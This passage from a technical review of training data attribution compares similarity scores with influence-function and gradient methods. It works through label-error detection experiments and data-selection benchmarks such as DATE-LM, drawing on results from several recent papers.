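The decomposition by Li and colleagues, outlined earlier, takes only a few steps to derive. Write $o(x)$ for the model's outputs on an input $x$, such as one logit per class, and $J_x$ for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters. The training loss on an example depends on the parameters only through these outputs, and so does the behavior surrogate $f$ on the query. The chain rule therefore splits each gradient in two:

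$$\nabla_\theta L(z)=J_x^\top s_L,\qquad \nabla_\theta f=J_q^\top s_f,$$

where $s_L$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs on the training example, and $s_f$ is the derivative of the behavior with respect to the outputs on the query. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla_\theta L(z)$. To a first approximation, it changes the behavior by

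$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f^\top\,\nabla_\theta L(z)\;=\;-\eta\; s_f^\top\,\big(J_q J_x^\top\big)\,s_L .$$

The training signal, $s_L$, is the correction needed to match the example's label. With the usual classification loss, it equals the predicted probabilities minus the label (1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others), so it is close to zero once the model fits the example. The behavior signal, $s_f$, describes how the behavior under study changes with each output on the query. The kernel between them, $J_qJ_x^\top$, measures how much a change in the outputs on the training input affects the outputs on the query through their shared parameters.

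If the model re-optimizes instead of taking a single step, the kernel gains an inverse Hessian and becomes $J_qH^{-1}J_x^\top$, while the two signals do not change. For a given behavior, gradient similarity and the influence function therefore differ only in the kernel. Representation similarity drops the signals and uses only a simple kernel, the inner product of two sets of internal activations.

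Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats, dogs and rabbits, and two training photos labeled "cat" are equally similar to a query photo of a cat. The model gives photo A probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for rabbit, and photo B probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Assume a step size of 1 and a kernel that carries the change in each output over to the query at full strength. Training on photo A then raises the query's cat logit by 0.5, and training on photo B raises it by 0.6. If the behavior is instead the margin of the cat logit over the dog logit, photo A raises it by 0.9 and photo B by 0.7. The ranking reverses, but representation similarity ties the two photos in both cases.

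The missing signals can matter a great deal. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 had a wrong answer and another 500 had an explanation from a different question. They used average precision to measure how well each method found each kind of corruption. A random ranking scores about 0.1 on this measure. Representation similarity scored 0.100 for the wrong answers and 0.102 for the mismatched explanations. With both missing signals restored, it scored 0.984 and 0.509, respectively.

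Neither signal was enough alone, although the training signal accounted for all the improvement in a parallel test on mislabeled images. The choice of layer also mattered, as the scores were only 0.320 and 0.116 with activations from the last layer. Representation similarity without the signals did no better than chance at finding the corrupted examples, so it can't explain why a gradient method succeeds at that task.

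### Similarity as an exact influence

Li and colleagues construct the artificial intervention that makes feature similarity an exact influence as follows. Freeze the model's features $\phi(x)$ and put a linear readout on top, so that the output is $w^\top\phi(x)$. Let the behavior be the readout on the query, $w^\top\phi(q)$. Now take one gradient step on the artificial loss $-w^\top\phi(x)$, which falls as the output on the training input rises, whatever its label. The gradient of this loss is $-\phi(x)$, so the step gives

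$$w' = w+\eta\,\phi(x),\qquad w'^\top\phi(q)-w^\top\phi(q)=\eta\,\langle\phi(q),\phi(x)\rangle .$$

The readout is linear in $w$, so the result is exact. Because $\eta$ is the same for every training example, ranking examples by this effect is the same as ranking them by similarity.

This doesn't make similarity a prediction about retraining. Retraining without an example uses the real loss, which depends on the labels. Retraining also finds a new optimum for all the remaining data instead of taking one step, and in a neural network it changes the features.

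An example's leave-one-out effect and its cosine similarity to the query can differ completely, even if the features stay fixed. Suppose the training loss has a unique minimum, where one example has zero gradient because the model fits it perfectly. Deleting this example doesn't move the minimum, so its leave-one-out effect is zero. But the example may be identical to the query and so have the highest possible cosine similarity.

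Any list of scores, even random numbers, can also be made exact in this sense by defining the intervention on each example as adding its score to the model's output on the query. The proof is useful because it states the behavior and intervention for which a similarity score would be correct, so a researcher can judge whether they are the ones of interest.

### Different questions and inexact answers

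Li and colleagues distinguish specification mismatch, where two methods disagree because they target different quantities, from approximation error. Better computation can reduce approximation error but cannot remove a mismatch. So a similarity score may have no approximation error and still predict the effects of retraining badly.

Their FashionMNIST experiment shows how large the effect of a mismatch can be. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 candidate examples, changed one part of the specification at a time and compared the rankings by Kendall's $\tau$. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way, minus the share they order oppositely.

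| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ | Overlap of top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Behavior | Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 93% |
| Behavior | Query loss and query logit | 0.408 | 79% |
| Intervention | Deletion and upweighting by 0.00001 | 0.980 | 94% |
| Intervention | Deletion and upweighting by 0.1 | 0.771 | 59% |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 91% |
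| Training process | One step and re-optimization (inverse Hessian) | 0.043 | 38% |

The soft margin gives the same ranking as the query loss because each is a strictly monotonic function of the other. The hard margin, which subtracts the largest competing logit from the correct one, is not a monotonic function of the loss.

In the last comparison, the full rankings are almost unrelated, but they share 38% of their top 5%, when chance would give 5%. A downstream task that uses only the top of a ranking could therefore give similar results for two quantities that have little else in common.

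Li and colleagues isolated approximation error by comparing each estimate with a reference that used the same specification. The linear estimate of how a single training step changes query loss ranked examples less accurately as the step grew. The estimate for the query logit stayed accurate because the logit is linear in this model's parameters. The inverse-Hessian estimate of the effect of upweighting also became less accurate as the added weight increased.

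A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 gave similar results for changes in the behavior and the training process. But the rankings for deletion and upweighting were almost unrelated, with $\tau$ between −0.05 and 0.06. The two effects had matching signs for only 5% to 11% of candidates, even after the experimenters reversed the sign for deletion to make them comparable. This may be because re-optimizing the network shifted the query loss in the same direction under either intervention, by more than the example itself did.

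### How far the two rankings overlap

Anders and colleagues measured how much similarity and influence rankings overlap for language models. They had six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters complete 100 short prompts, such as "A cat's favorite activity is usually". For each prompt and completion, they ranked 100,000 web documents once by BM25 and once by the absolute value of their EK-FAC influence.

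For OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents on average. The top-100 lists from two unrelated rankings of 100,000 documents would share about 0.1%, so the overlap is far above chance, though most of each list is different. The overlap varied widely between queries. The top three documents matched closely for "Renewable energy sources include", but the lists did not resemble each other for "If you look closely, you will notice".

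Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were also in EK-FAC's top 1,000, while only 28% of EK-FAC's top 100 were in BM25's top 1,000. This asymmetry would make sense if shared words were one of several reasons for a high influence score.

The asymmetry also matters for a proposal by Anders and colleagues. Because EK-FAC needs far more computation than BM25, they suggest retrieving candidates with BM25 and refining the list with EK-FAC. But if BM25 retrieved 1,000 candidates, it would miss about 72 of the 100 documents that EK-FAC ranks highest.

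A plain gradient dot product, which ignores curvature, shared only 1% of its top 100 with BM25, compared with 11% for EK-FAC. Anders and colleagues conclude that better influence estimators agree more with similarity, but they didn't retrain models to test which estimator was better.

The overlap could also increase because the inverse Hessian and BM25 both make rankings more specific to the query, even if EK-FAC predicted retraining no better than the dot product. A plain dot product tends to favor documents with large gradients, whatever the query. The inverse Hessian gives less weight to directions that many documents share, much as BM25 gives less weight to common words.

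Overlap alone can't show which ranking is right. If documents that resemble a response did shape it, an accurate influence method should agree with BM25, so agreement doesn't count against the method. The 89% disagreement also doesn't show that EK-FAC finds influential documents that word matching misses, because estimation errors would reduce the overlap too. Using absolute values makes the overlap harder to interpret, because a document that made the response less likely counts as much as one that made it more likely.

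Anders and colleagues also used the same sample of documents for all six models, including Llama 3.2, whose developer has not published its training data. EK-FAC can score any text, whether or not the model trained on it.

Task success can distinguish EK-FAC from BM25 only where their lists of top-ranked documents differ. An experimenter could delete the documents that only EK-FAC ranks highly, retrain, and compare the result with that of deleting the documents that only BM25 ranks highly.

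### Encoder similarity against retraining in image models

Image generators allow a more demanding test, because small ones take little compute to retrain and a generated image often has many look-alikes in the training data. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods on diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. If experimenters delete random training images and retrain, the new model turns the same starting noise into nearly the same image. A clear change in the image therefore indicates that the deleted data mattered.

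Each method selected the top 2% of training images for each of 20 generated images. For each method, the experimenters deleted all the images it had selected, between 21% and 32% of the data, and retrained the model from scratch. They regenerated the 20 images from the same noise and measured how much each had changed, using four image-similarity metrics. The scores below show how reliably these changes exceeded those from random deletion, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

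| Method | Basis of the ranking | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (art) | MS-COCO (captioned photos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Image encoder | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO | Image encoder | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | Gradients | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | Gradients | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | Making the model unlearn the query | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | Gradients | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
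| TIDE | Embeddings trained to imitate TID | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

The encoders did poorly on the first two datasets, even though their top-ranked images looked plausible. For a generated skateboarding picture, every method ranked skateboarding scenes highest. For a generated car, every method except D-TRAK retrieved mostly cars. D-TRAK also retrieved boats, aircraft and a dog, yet it did at least as well as the encoders on that dataset after retraining. Liu and colleagues conclude that plausible top-ranked images are not by themselves evidence of faithful attribution.

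The encoders may have done worse partly because they deleted less data in total, since they often chose the same typical images for several queries. On ArtBench-10, CLIP deleted 20.7% of the training set and TID deleted 28.5%. This can't account for the whole difference, because DINO and DAS each deleted 27.5% of CIFAR-10 and scored 0.631 and 0.762, respectively.

The choice of measure also matters. On MS-COCO, when the experimenters measured change in CLIP's own feature space, DINO scored highest, at 0.811, compared with 0.788 for TID.

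TID, one of the two methods Liu and colleagues introduce, complicates the contrast between similarity and attribution. It uses the gradient of the sum of the network's outputs rather than the gradient of the training loss. In Li and colleagues' decomposition, it keeps a kernel with curvature and replaces both signals with constants. It then squares the result, removing the sign. TID is therefore strictly a similarity score that depends only on how alike two inputs are to the model.

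Restoring the part of the training signal that the derivation called for barely changed TID's score on CIFAR-10, from 0.835 to 0.832. Using gradients of the usual training loss instead lowered it to 0.757. The missing signals therefore don't seem to explain why CLIP and DINO did so much worse. More likely, their features correspond poorly to how the diffusion model learns. TIDE's results fit this explanation, because it ranks images by ordinary cosine similarity but uses embeddings trained on the diffusion model's own activations.

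In the corrupted science questions, the fault was in the answer or explanation, so similarity between the questions did not help identify it. In image generation, by contrast, the training image is itself the target.

Similarity does better when the task is to identify a whole group of influential images. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and ten more models that each left out one of the ten classes. For each of 2,048 generated images, they determined which class's removal most reduced the image's estimated likelihood. Average CLIP similarity picked the right class 66.2% of the time, ahead of D-TRAK at 60.9% and TRAK at 11.8%, which was close to chance. DAS reached 71.6%, and Murata and colleagues' own method, which fine-tunes the model to forget each class, reached 72.7%. CLIP took less than a minute for all the images, while DAS took more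 than 35 hours. The gap between CLIP and the forgetting method was wider when the groups were 16 artistic styles, with CLIP at 33.8% and the forgetting method at 45.6%.

In another experiment, similarity was the most accurate method. In *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*, Briq, Fried and colleagues (2026) sorted 28,000 celebrity portraits into 12 clusters using the encoder DINOv2. They then retrained a flow-matching model, a type of generator closely related to diffusion models, without each cluster in turn. For each of 512 generated faces, they checked which cluster's removal changed the image most. Choosing the cluster whose center was most similar to the face in DINOv2's feature space gave the right answer 32.2% of the time, compared with 25.0% for gradient similarity and 8.3% for a random choice.

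Two sets of retrained models that differed only in their random seed gave the same most influential cluster 25% of the time. DINOv2 similarity therefore matched one set's result more often than a second set did. This can happen because each retraining run adds its own random variation, while the similarity ranking stays the same. Averaging the effects over five seeds raised DINOv2's success rate to 51.6% and gradient similarity's to 33.3%.

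DINOv2 had an advantage in this test because it was also used to form the clusters. When Briq and colleagues formed the clusters with CLIP instead, the best DINOv2 ranking still came first at 18.9%, followed by CLIP at 17.8% and gradient similarity at 13.3%. The comparison also left out stronger attribution methods such as DAS, so it shows only that similarity can beat a simple gradient method.

Group size may explain much of the difference between these experiments. Choosing one of about a dozen visibly different groups is easier for an image encoder than finding the most influential 2% of individual images.

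Similarity can therefore predict the effects of retraining well, often with a tiny fraction of the compute that attribution requires. Showing that an attribution method partly measures similarity does not refute it. Researchers should test how much its scores improve a prediction of retraining effects that already uses the best available similarity baseline.

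## Label-error detection

An experimenter who plants wrong labels in a training set knows exactly which examples a detector should find. This makes label-error detection one of the cheapest tests of an attribution method. The usual procedure, which Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *dattri*, a software library and benchmark, has four steps:

1. Change the labels of some training examples, typically 10% or 20% of them.
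2. Train a model on the altered data.
3. Score every training example and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Inspect the list from the top and count how many altered labels appear, and how early.

The result is usually an area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabeled example ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two of ten examples are mislabeled and a method ranks them first and fourth. The first outranks all eight correct examples and the fourth outranks six, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list. At the rank of each mislabeled example, it takes the share of examples up to that point that are mislabeled (1/1 and 2/4), then averages these shares to get 0.75. A random ranking has an AUC of about 0.5 and an average precision close to the share of all labels that are wrong.

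The test needs only one training run. Researchers have therefore used it to check influence functions where leave-one-out retraining was infeasible, as Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova note in *Make Every Example Count* (2023).

### Two different predictions

Most experimenters rank examples by self-influence, which predicts how removing an example would change the model's loss on that example. It doesn't predict the effect on any other input. Koh and Liang chose it because they assumed that the person cleaning the data had no test set.

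Other experimenters score each training example by how much removing it would improve the model's behavior on a small set with verified labels. In the procedure that *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) describes, people then re-examine or delete the most harmful examples. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) presents a variant that scores training examples by their effect on misclassified test images. In its experiments on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, examples with flipped labels tended to contribute to the errors, while most other examples reduced the loss on the misclassified images.

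Self-influence and trusted-set scores can conflict. Suppose a training set contains a single photo of a penguin, correctly labeled "bird". Removing it would greatly raise the model's loss on that photo, so its self-influence is high, and an inspector who checks the highest scores first would see it early. If the trusted set also contains penguins, removing the photo would make the model worse on them too, so a trusted-set score would mark it as helpful.

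Neither prediction is the same as predicting that a label is wrong, so even exact scores could miss errors. A wrong label among hundreds of similar, correctly labeled examples may do almost no harm, and a correct label on a confusing image may do some harm.

### Self-influence in logistic regression

For logistic regression, the relation between self-influence and loss is simple enough to write down. For an example with features $x$ and label $y$, the gradient of the loss is $(\sigma-y)\,x$, where $\sigma$ is again the model's probability for label 1. Putting this gradient on both sides of the influence function, with the sign chosen so that a high score means the example supports its own label, gives

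$$(\sigma-y)^2\;x^\top H^{-1}x\;=\;(1-p)^2\,h,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the observed label. The residual, $1-p$, is the amount by which the model misses that label. The leverage, $h=x^\top H^{-1}x$, is large when few other examples constrain the model in the direction of $x$. Dividing the product by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the example's own loss after its removal.

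If all examples have the same leverage, self-influence ranks them in the same order as the loss does, because both $(1-p)^2$ and the loss, $-\ln p$, fall as $p$ rises. The following invented example gives leverage as a multiple of its value for a typical example.

| Example | Probability of observed label | Leverage | Loss | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | 0.05 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
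| Correct and typical | 0.90 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Correct but unusual | 0.60 | 8 | 0.51 | 1.28 |

Self-influence ranks the unusual but correctly labeled example above the one with the flipped label. In a large training set, where the approximation is good, removing the unusual example would raise its own loss by more, so the ranking isn't an estimation error. Even with perfectly accurate scores, an inspector would check the correct label first, whereas sorting by loss would put the flipped label first.

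A cruder influence estimate can be better at detecting label errors. Without the inverse Hessian, the score is the squared length of the gradient, $(1-p)^2\lVert x\rVert^2$. If the three examples have features of equal length, their scores are proportional to 0.90, 0.01 and 0.16, and the flipped label ranks first again. TracIn's self-influence is a sum of such squared lengths over checkpoints. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) likewise describes self-influence from gradient-based methods in general as computing the magnitude of each example's gradient.

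According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), any one-of-a-kind example should also score high, since only the example itself can reduce its loss. Bejan and colleagues note that high-scoring examples can be mislabeled, ambiguous, unlike the rest of the data, or simply hard. Researchers use the score for opposite purposes. According to *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024), they commonly use it both to detect mislabeled examples and to identify important ones when pruning a dataset.

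### High loss as the rival explanation

Similarity to the query can't explain why self-influence finds label errors, because each example is its own query and therefore matches it perfectly. The rival explanation is that the scores find examples with labels to which the model assigns low probability, which the loss already measures.

Koh and Liang compared self-influence with training loss in a spam experiment, which they repeated 40 times with different flipped labels. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence repaired the data more efficiently than checking those with the highest loss, which is evidence that leverage can help. Zhu and Cangelosi describe self-influence as better grounded than simpler heuristics such as loss, but they report no comparison with loss.

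Training loss is a weak form of this baseline for neural networks, which can memorize wrong labels until their loss is close to zero. A better one is the held-out loss, which comes from a model that did not train on the example. It has an exact relation to self-influence:

$$L(z,\hat\theta_{-z})\;=\;L(z,\hat\theta)\;+\;\big[L(z,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z,\hat\theta)\big].$$

The left side is the held-out loss, and the bracket is the exact leave-one-out self-influence. If a network has memorized every label, the training loss $L(z,\hat\theta)$ is near zero for every example, so exact self-influence and held-out loss give almost the same ranking. A developer can approximate that ranking without an attribution method by splitting the data into five parts and training five models, each without one part.

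However, memorization harms the usual estimates of self-influence, because the gradient of a memorized example is also close to zero. Trusted-set scores depend on the same gradient. In *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that these scores became ineffective once a network had converged on noisy labels. They tested TracIn and LiSSA, an iterative approximation of the inverse Hessian calculation. On their noisiest set of CIFAR-10 labels, LiSSA's AUC rose from 0.658 to 0.790 when they used the training checkpoint that gave the best result.

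Held-out loss has detected label errors well on its own. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model on each task and ranked held-out texts by their loss. They compared this ranking with confident learning, an established method that adjusts a classifier's predicted probabilities. On film reviews, where human workers judged the suspected errors, the area under the precision-recall curve (a measure close to average precision) was 0.58 for the loss and 0.24 for confident learning. Much of that advantage came from the stronger underlying model, since confident learning applied to a language model did not improve on the loss. Chong and colleagues did not test attribution methods.

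In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) compared ten detectors of both kinds, including self-influence, TracIn and plain loss, on 19 text and tabular datasets. They found no clear winner, although they could not tune every method fully. The most consistent detector, AGRA, compares the direction of an example's gradient with the average gradient of a batch of other examples. Each detector worked better on datasets where the underlying model predicted better, so a high AUC partly reflects the model's quality.

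Comparing attribution methods only with each other can't show whether they find label errors because their scores are accurate or because they all depend on loss. *Integrated Influence* (2025) flipped 10% of the labels in training sets of 1,000 images, and all the methods it tested reached similar AUCs. In *f-INE* (2025), which used handwritten digits with 20% of the labels wrong, the paper's own method outperformed TRAK by 13.85% and influence functions by 3.83%, but TracIn, whose score is built from gradient lengths, came within 0.05% of it.

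Experimenters can also adjust a score to suit the task. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) divides each self-influence score by the sum of the scores of the top-ranked training examples, using the top 10 for one network and the top 100 for another because those numbers worked best for detection. The adjusted score may find more errors, but it no longer estimates the change in loss.

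### Random flips and natural errors

A randomly flipped label usually has nothing to do with the input, so it is easy to detect by its loss. Human annotators, by contrast, make mistakes because the input is ambiguous or because they have misunderstood a rule. Garima and colleagues made their planted errors somewhat more plausible by choosing the incorrect label that a model scored highest, but that may not be the label a person would choose by mistake.

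Chong and colleagues created more realistic errors than random label flips by replacing final labels with those of annotators who had disagreed. Random flips produced high, distinctive losses, while the losses for human errors overlapped heavily with those of correct examples. Losses for errors that workers confirmed in film reviews showed the same overlap. Human errors also follow patterns in the text, so a model can learn them as if they were correct.

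A detector that succeeds at finding randomly flipped labels may not do as well on natural errors. George and colleagues tested this by corrupting the same datasets in two ways. In one version, they gave each example a random label with a probability of 30%. In the other, they used labels from imperfect automatic rules, such as a company might write to avoid labeling by hand. They then filtered the data with each detector and measured the loss of a model trained on the remaining examples. They found no clear correlation between detectors' results on the two kinds of error.

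George and colleagues also found only a mild correlation between how well a detector ranked the errors and how well the final model performed. Most detectors removed a larger share of the rarer class, probably because its examples are hard to tell from errors, and losing them can hurt the model. When the filtering threshold was chosen on data with the same kinds of error, filtering did no better than training on all the data.

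Bejan and colleagues found that naturally noisy language data had both high and low self-influence, so deleting a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring examples can be ineffective. The rankings were fairly reproducible, though a reproducible ranking can still measure something other than label quality. When they retrained a question-answering model with a different random seed, data order and batch size, 78% to 88% of the top tenth stayed the same. The overlap was only 41% to 65% for a translation model trained on very noisy web text.

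Zhu and Cangelosi inspected the 20 images with the highest self-influence in the original MNIST data, which had no planted errors, and judged 16 to be wrongly labeled or ambiguous. This result is useful to someone cleaning the data, but it doesn't show how many errors the method missed, and it counts ambiguous images as successes.

The experiments by Ye and colleagues used labels from human annotators and a trusted set. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, their own method reached an AUC of 0.965, compared with about 0.66 for both LiSSA and TracIn. They present the result as evidence that their method estimates influence more accurately. They first tune the network on the trusted examples and then score each training example by

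$$g^\top H_{\text{val}}^{-1}\,g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the example's loss and $H_{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian on the trusted set. This has the same form as self-influence, and it is never negative. It therefore can't indicate whether an example helps or harms the trusted predictions, which is what a trusted-set score is meant to predict. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that all the scores are positive but consider them distinct enough to identify influential examples.

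An ablation by Ye and colleagues suggests that the method's success comes from squaring the gradient. With the tuned network and the standard first-order formula, which is signed, the AUC was 0.415, worse than chance. Changing only the estimate of the loss change to the squared form raised the AUC to 0.959. A network tuned on clean data will tend to have both a large gradient and a high loss on any example whose label it gives low probability. Sorting examples by their loss under the tuned network is therefore the obvious baseline, but Ye and colleagues compared their method only with other influence estimators.

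### The same estimator with a different surrogate

Li and colleagues showed how much a detection result can depend on the behavior surrogate. They trained an image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of them with random wrong labels, and used 5,000 correctly labeled images as the trusted set. They used each attribution method to rank the training examples by estimated harm to predictions on the trusted set, defining the behavior as the loss, the logit of the correct class, or the hard margin. They then removed the top 10% of each ranking and retrained the classifier from scratch. The table shows some of their results.

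| Method | Behavior surrogate | Average precision | Wrong labels in top 10% | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.198 | 20% | −1.67 |
| Representation similarity | None | 0.216 | 22% | −2.70 |
| TracIn | Loss | 0.349 | 54% | +1.06 |
| TracIn | Correct-class logit | 0.602 | 83% | +3.20 |
| LiSSA | Loss | 0.535 | 65% | +1.40 |
| LiSSA | Correct-class logit | 0.421 | 49% | +0.11 |
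| LiSSA | Hard margin | 0.587 | 78% | +2.21 |

Representation similarity ignores labels and performed close to chance, as it did on the corrupted science questions. Adding the training signal raised its average precision from 0.218 to 0.337 in a separate run, while adding only the behavior signal had almost no effect.

Changing the surrogate from the loss to the logit raised TracIn's average precision from 0.349 to 0.602. The method stayed the same but estimated a different quantity. One likely reason for the improvement is that the loss gives most weight to trusted images that the classifier gets wrong, while the logit weights all trusted images equally.

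Switching the surrogate from the loss to the logit made LiSSA worse. The choice of surrogate therefore determines which method appears better, since LiSSA beats TracIn with the loss but loses to it with the logit. The choice of metric also matters. With the loss as surrogate, TracIn's AUC was 0.501, which is chance, yet 81% of the examples in the top 1% of its ranking had wrong labels.

The accuracy gains after retraining closely follow the number of wrong labels removed, so they don't directly support the attribution scores. Across the twelve rankings that Li and colleagues tested, the Spearman correlation between the share of wrong labels in the top 10% and the change in accuracy is 0.96. Removing the examples that TracIn ranked highest by the logit improved accuracy by 3.20 points. TracIn's top 10% contained about 3,740 wrong labels with the logit, compared with about 2,420 with the loss.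 Any other method that found 3,740 wrong labels would probably have produced a similar gain, even if it could not predict the effect of removing a particular example.

The smaller differences in the table may be noise, because Li and colleagues retrained only once for each of three seeds. Removing a random 1% of the data appeared to reduce performance by 2.58 points, more than removing a random 10% did. They also did not rank the CIFAR-10 images by loss, so their experiment does not show how much of TracIn's success a plain loss ranking would have matched.

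## Data selection

Nobody knows which subset of a large pool of training examples is best, so data selection has no equivalent of planted label errors. The experimenter can judge the attribution scores only by the performance of a model trained on the chosen examples.

The usual aim is to find the subset $S$ of the pool $D$ that minimizes the average loss on a small query set from the target task:

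$$\hat S=\arg\min_{S\subseteq D,\;|S|=B}\;\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}L(q_j,\theta_S).$$

Here $B$ is the budget, or number of examples to select, $q_1,\dots,q_M$ are the queries, and $\theta_S$ are the parameters after training on $S$. An exact answer would require training a model on every subset of size $B$. Selection methods instead score the candidates one at a time and build a subset from the scores.

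### The parts of the pipeline

The result of a data-selection experiment depends on six parts of the pipeline. The data representation turns each text into a vector, such as a compressed gradient. The query set stands in for the target task. The selection rule uses similarities between candidate texts and queries to choose a subset, and the budget fixes its size. The training run varies with the starting model, length and random seed. A benchmark then converts the trained model's answers into a number. An attribution method supplies only the representation and the scores computed from it, but changing any other part can also raise or lower the result.

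Earlier papers often changed several parts of the experiment at once. Xia and colleagues tested LESS by selecting 13,533 examples from one collection of instructions. The paper that introduced RDS+, a similarity baseline, selected 10,000 from another collection, using a different rule. RDS+ represents a text by a weighted average of a language model's internal activations, with more weight on later words. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* separates the representation from the selection rule so that each can be varied independently.

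Two of the rules it compares are the "doubly greedy" rule, which Xia and colleagues used, and the round-robin rule. The doubly greedy rule scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any query and selects the highest-scoring candidates. The round-robin rule cycles through the queries, selecting the most similar remaining candidate for each. Suppose one query has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to its two best candidates, and another has 0.6 and 0.5 to two different ones. With a budget of two, the doubly greedy rule selects both candidates for the first query, while round-robin selects one for each. In a test of five rules on the same LESS scores, the doubly greedy rule consistently did worse than the others on three of five tasks.

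Selection by text quality shows the same effect. In *Learning from the Best, Differently*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of selected web text. Some of their scores were based on perplexity, a measure of how well a reference model predicts a text. With these scores, average accuracy was 0.627 when they took the top of the ranking and 0.639 when they sampled from a wider range of it, compared with 0.632 for random selection. Whether the scores appeared to help or harm therefore depended on the selection rule.

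The difference was larger when data were selected using an average of four quality scores. The reported averages are 0.586 for taking the top-scoring data and 0.637 for sampling, but the five task results printed beside them average 0.600 and 0.623. He and colleagues attribute the poor results from the top-scoring data to a lack of diversity. The same kind of redundancy led to the wrong choice with exact Shapley values in an earlier example.

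The query set can be very small. In *A Critical Look*, eight worked examples represent GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school math problems. The paper proves a bound that separates this problem from the choice of training data:

$$L_T(\theta_S)\;\le\;W_1(S,Q)+W_1(Q,T)+L_S(\theta_S)+\text{other terms}.$$

$L_T$ and $L_S$ are the average losses on the test set and on the selected data. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. A selection method tries to reduce the first term, the distance between the selected data and the queries, but it can't reduce the second, the distance between the queries and the test set. The proof assumes a form of loss that language models do not use, so the bound suggests what can go wrong in these experiments but isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

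### Selection results in DATE-LM

Jiao and colleagues designed DATE-LM to compare scoring methods. A researcher submits scores for a fixed pool and query set, and the benchmark selects the data, trains the model and evaluates it in the same way for every method. The released model checkpoints and short training runs reduce the compute needed.

The pretraining experiment used a model with one billion parameters, trained on web text and saved after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Each method selected 100,000 documents from a pool of one million. The query set was LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Training then continued for 200 steps on the selected documents, and the outcome measure was average accuracy on seven other benchmarks.

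| Method | What it scores | From 10,000 steps | From 30,000 steps | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1× |
| BM25 | Shared words | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1× |
| Representation similarity | Internal activations | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3× |
| Gradient similarity | Loss gradients | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11× |
| MATES | Learned estimate of a one-step effect | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13× |
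| Educational-value classifier | Quality of the text | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07× |

At 30,000 steps, gradient similarity beat random selection by 0.43 points. Rerunning a method with a new training seed changed the average by no more than 0.1, so the gain is probably larger than the noise from training. But BM25, which doesn't use the model, also beat random selection by 0.43 points, and the educational-value classifier, which uses neither the model nor the query set, beat it by 0.80.

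The experimenters also added random noise to the scores before selecting the top-scoring data, to make the selection more diverse. They tried four noise levels for each method, and the table gives each method's result at its best level. At poorly chosen levels, some methods did worse than random selection, which has no noise level to tune. Jiao and colleagues point out that the paper introducing MATES compared it with gradient similarity without tuning the noise level for gradient similarity, which may have put gradient similarity at a disadvantage.

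A result from MATES suggests that accurate scores may not be enough. MATES trains a small model to estimate how one training step on a document would change the loss on the query set. MATES-oracle, a version that requires much more compute, takes the step for each document and measures the change. It has almost no approximation error for that quantity, but it reached only 50.36 at 30,000 steps, compared with 50.63 for the classifier.

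The mismatch between the query set and the benchmarks may partly explain this. About 70% of the classifier's total gain over random selection came from three sets of school-level science questions, which educational text would plausibly help with. LAMBADA has little to do with school science, so a document's exact effect on LAMBADA loss may be a weak predictor of its effect on those questions. One-step effects also don't account for redundancy among the selected documents.

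### How large are the gaps in fine-tuning?

Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 instruction examples selected from a pool of 200,000. The targets were MMLU (questions on academic subjects), GSM8K and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). They report three separate runs of random selection and one figure for each of the other methods.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
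| Range of three random runs | 59.4–60.9 | 59.1–60.1 | 65.3–66.3 |
| Random average | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
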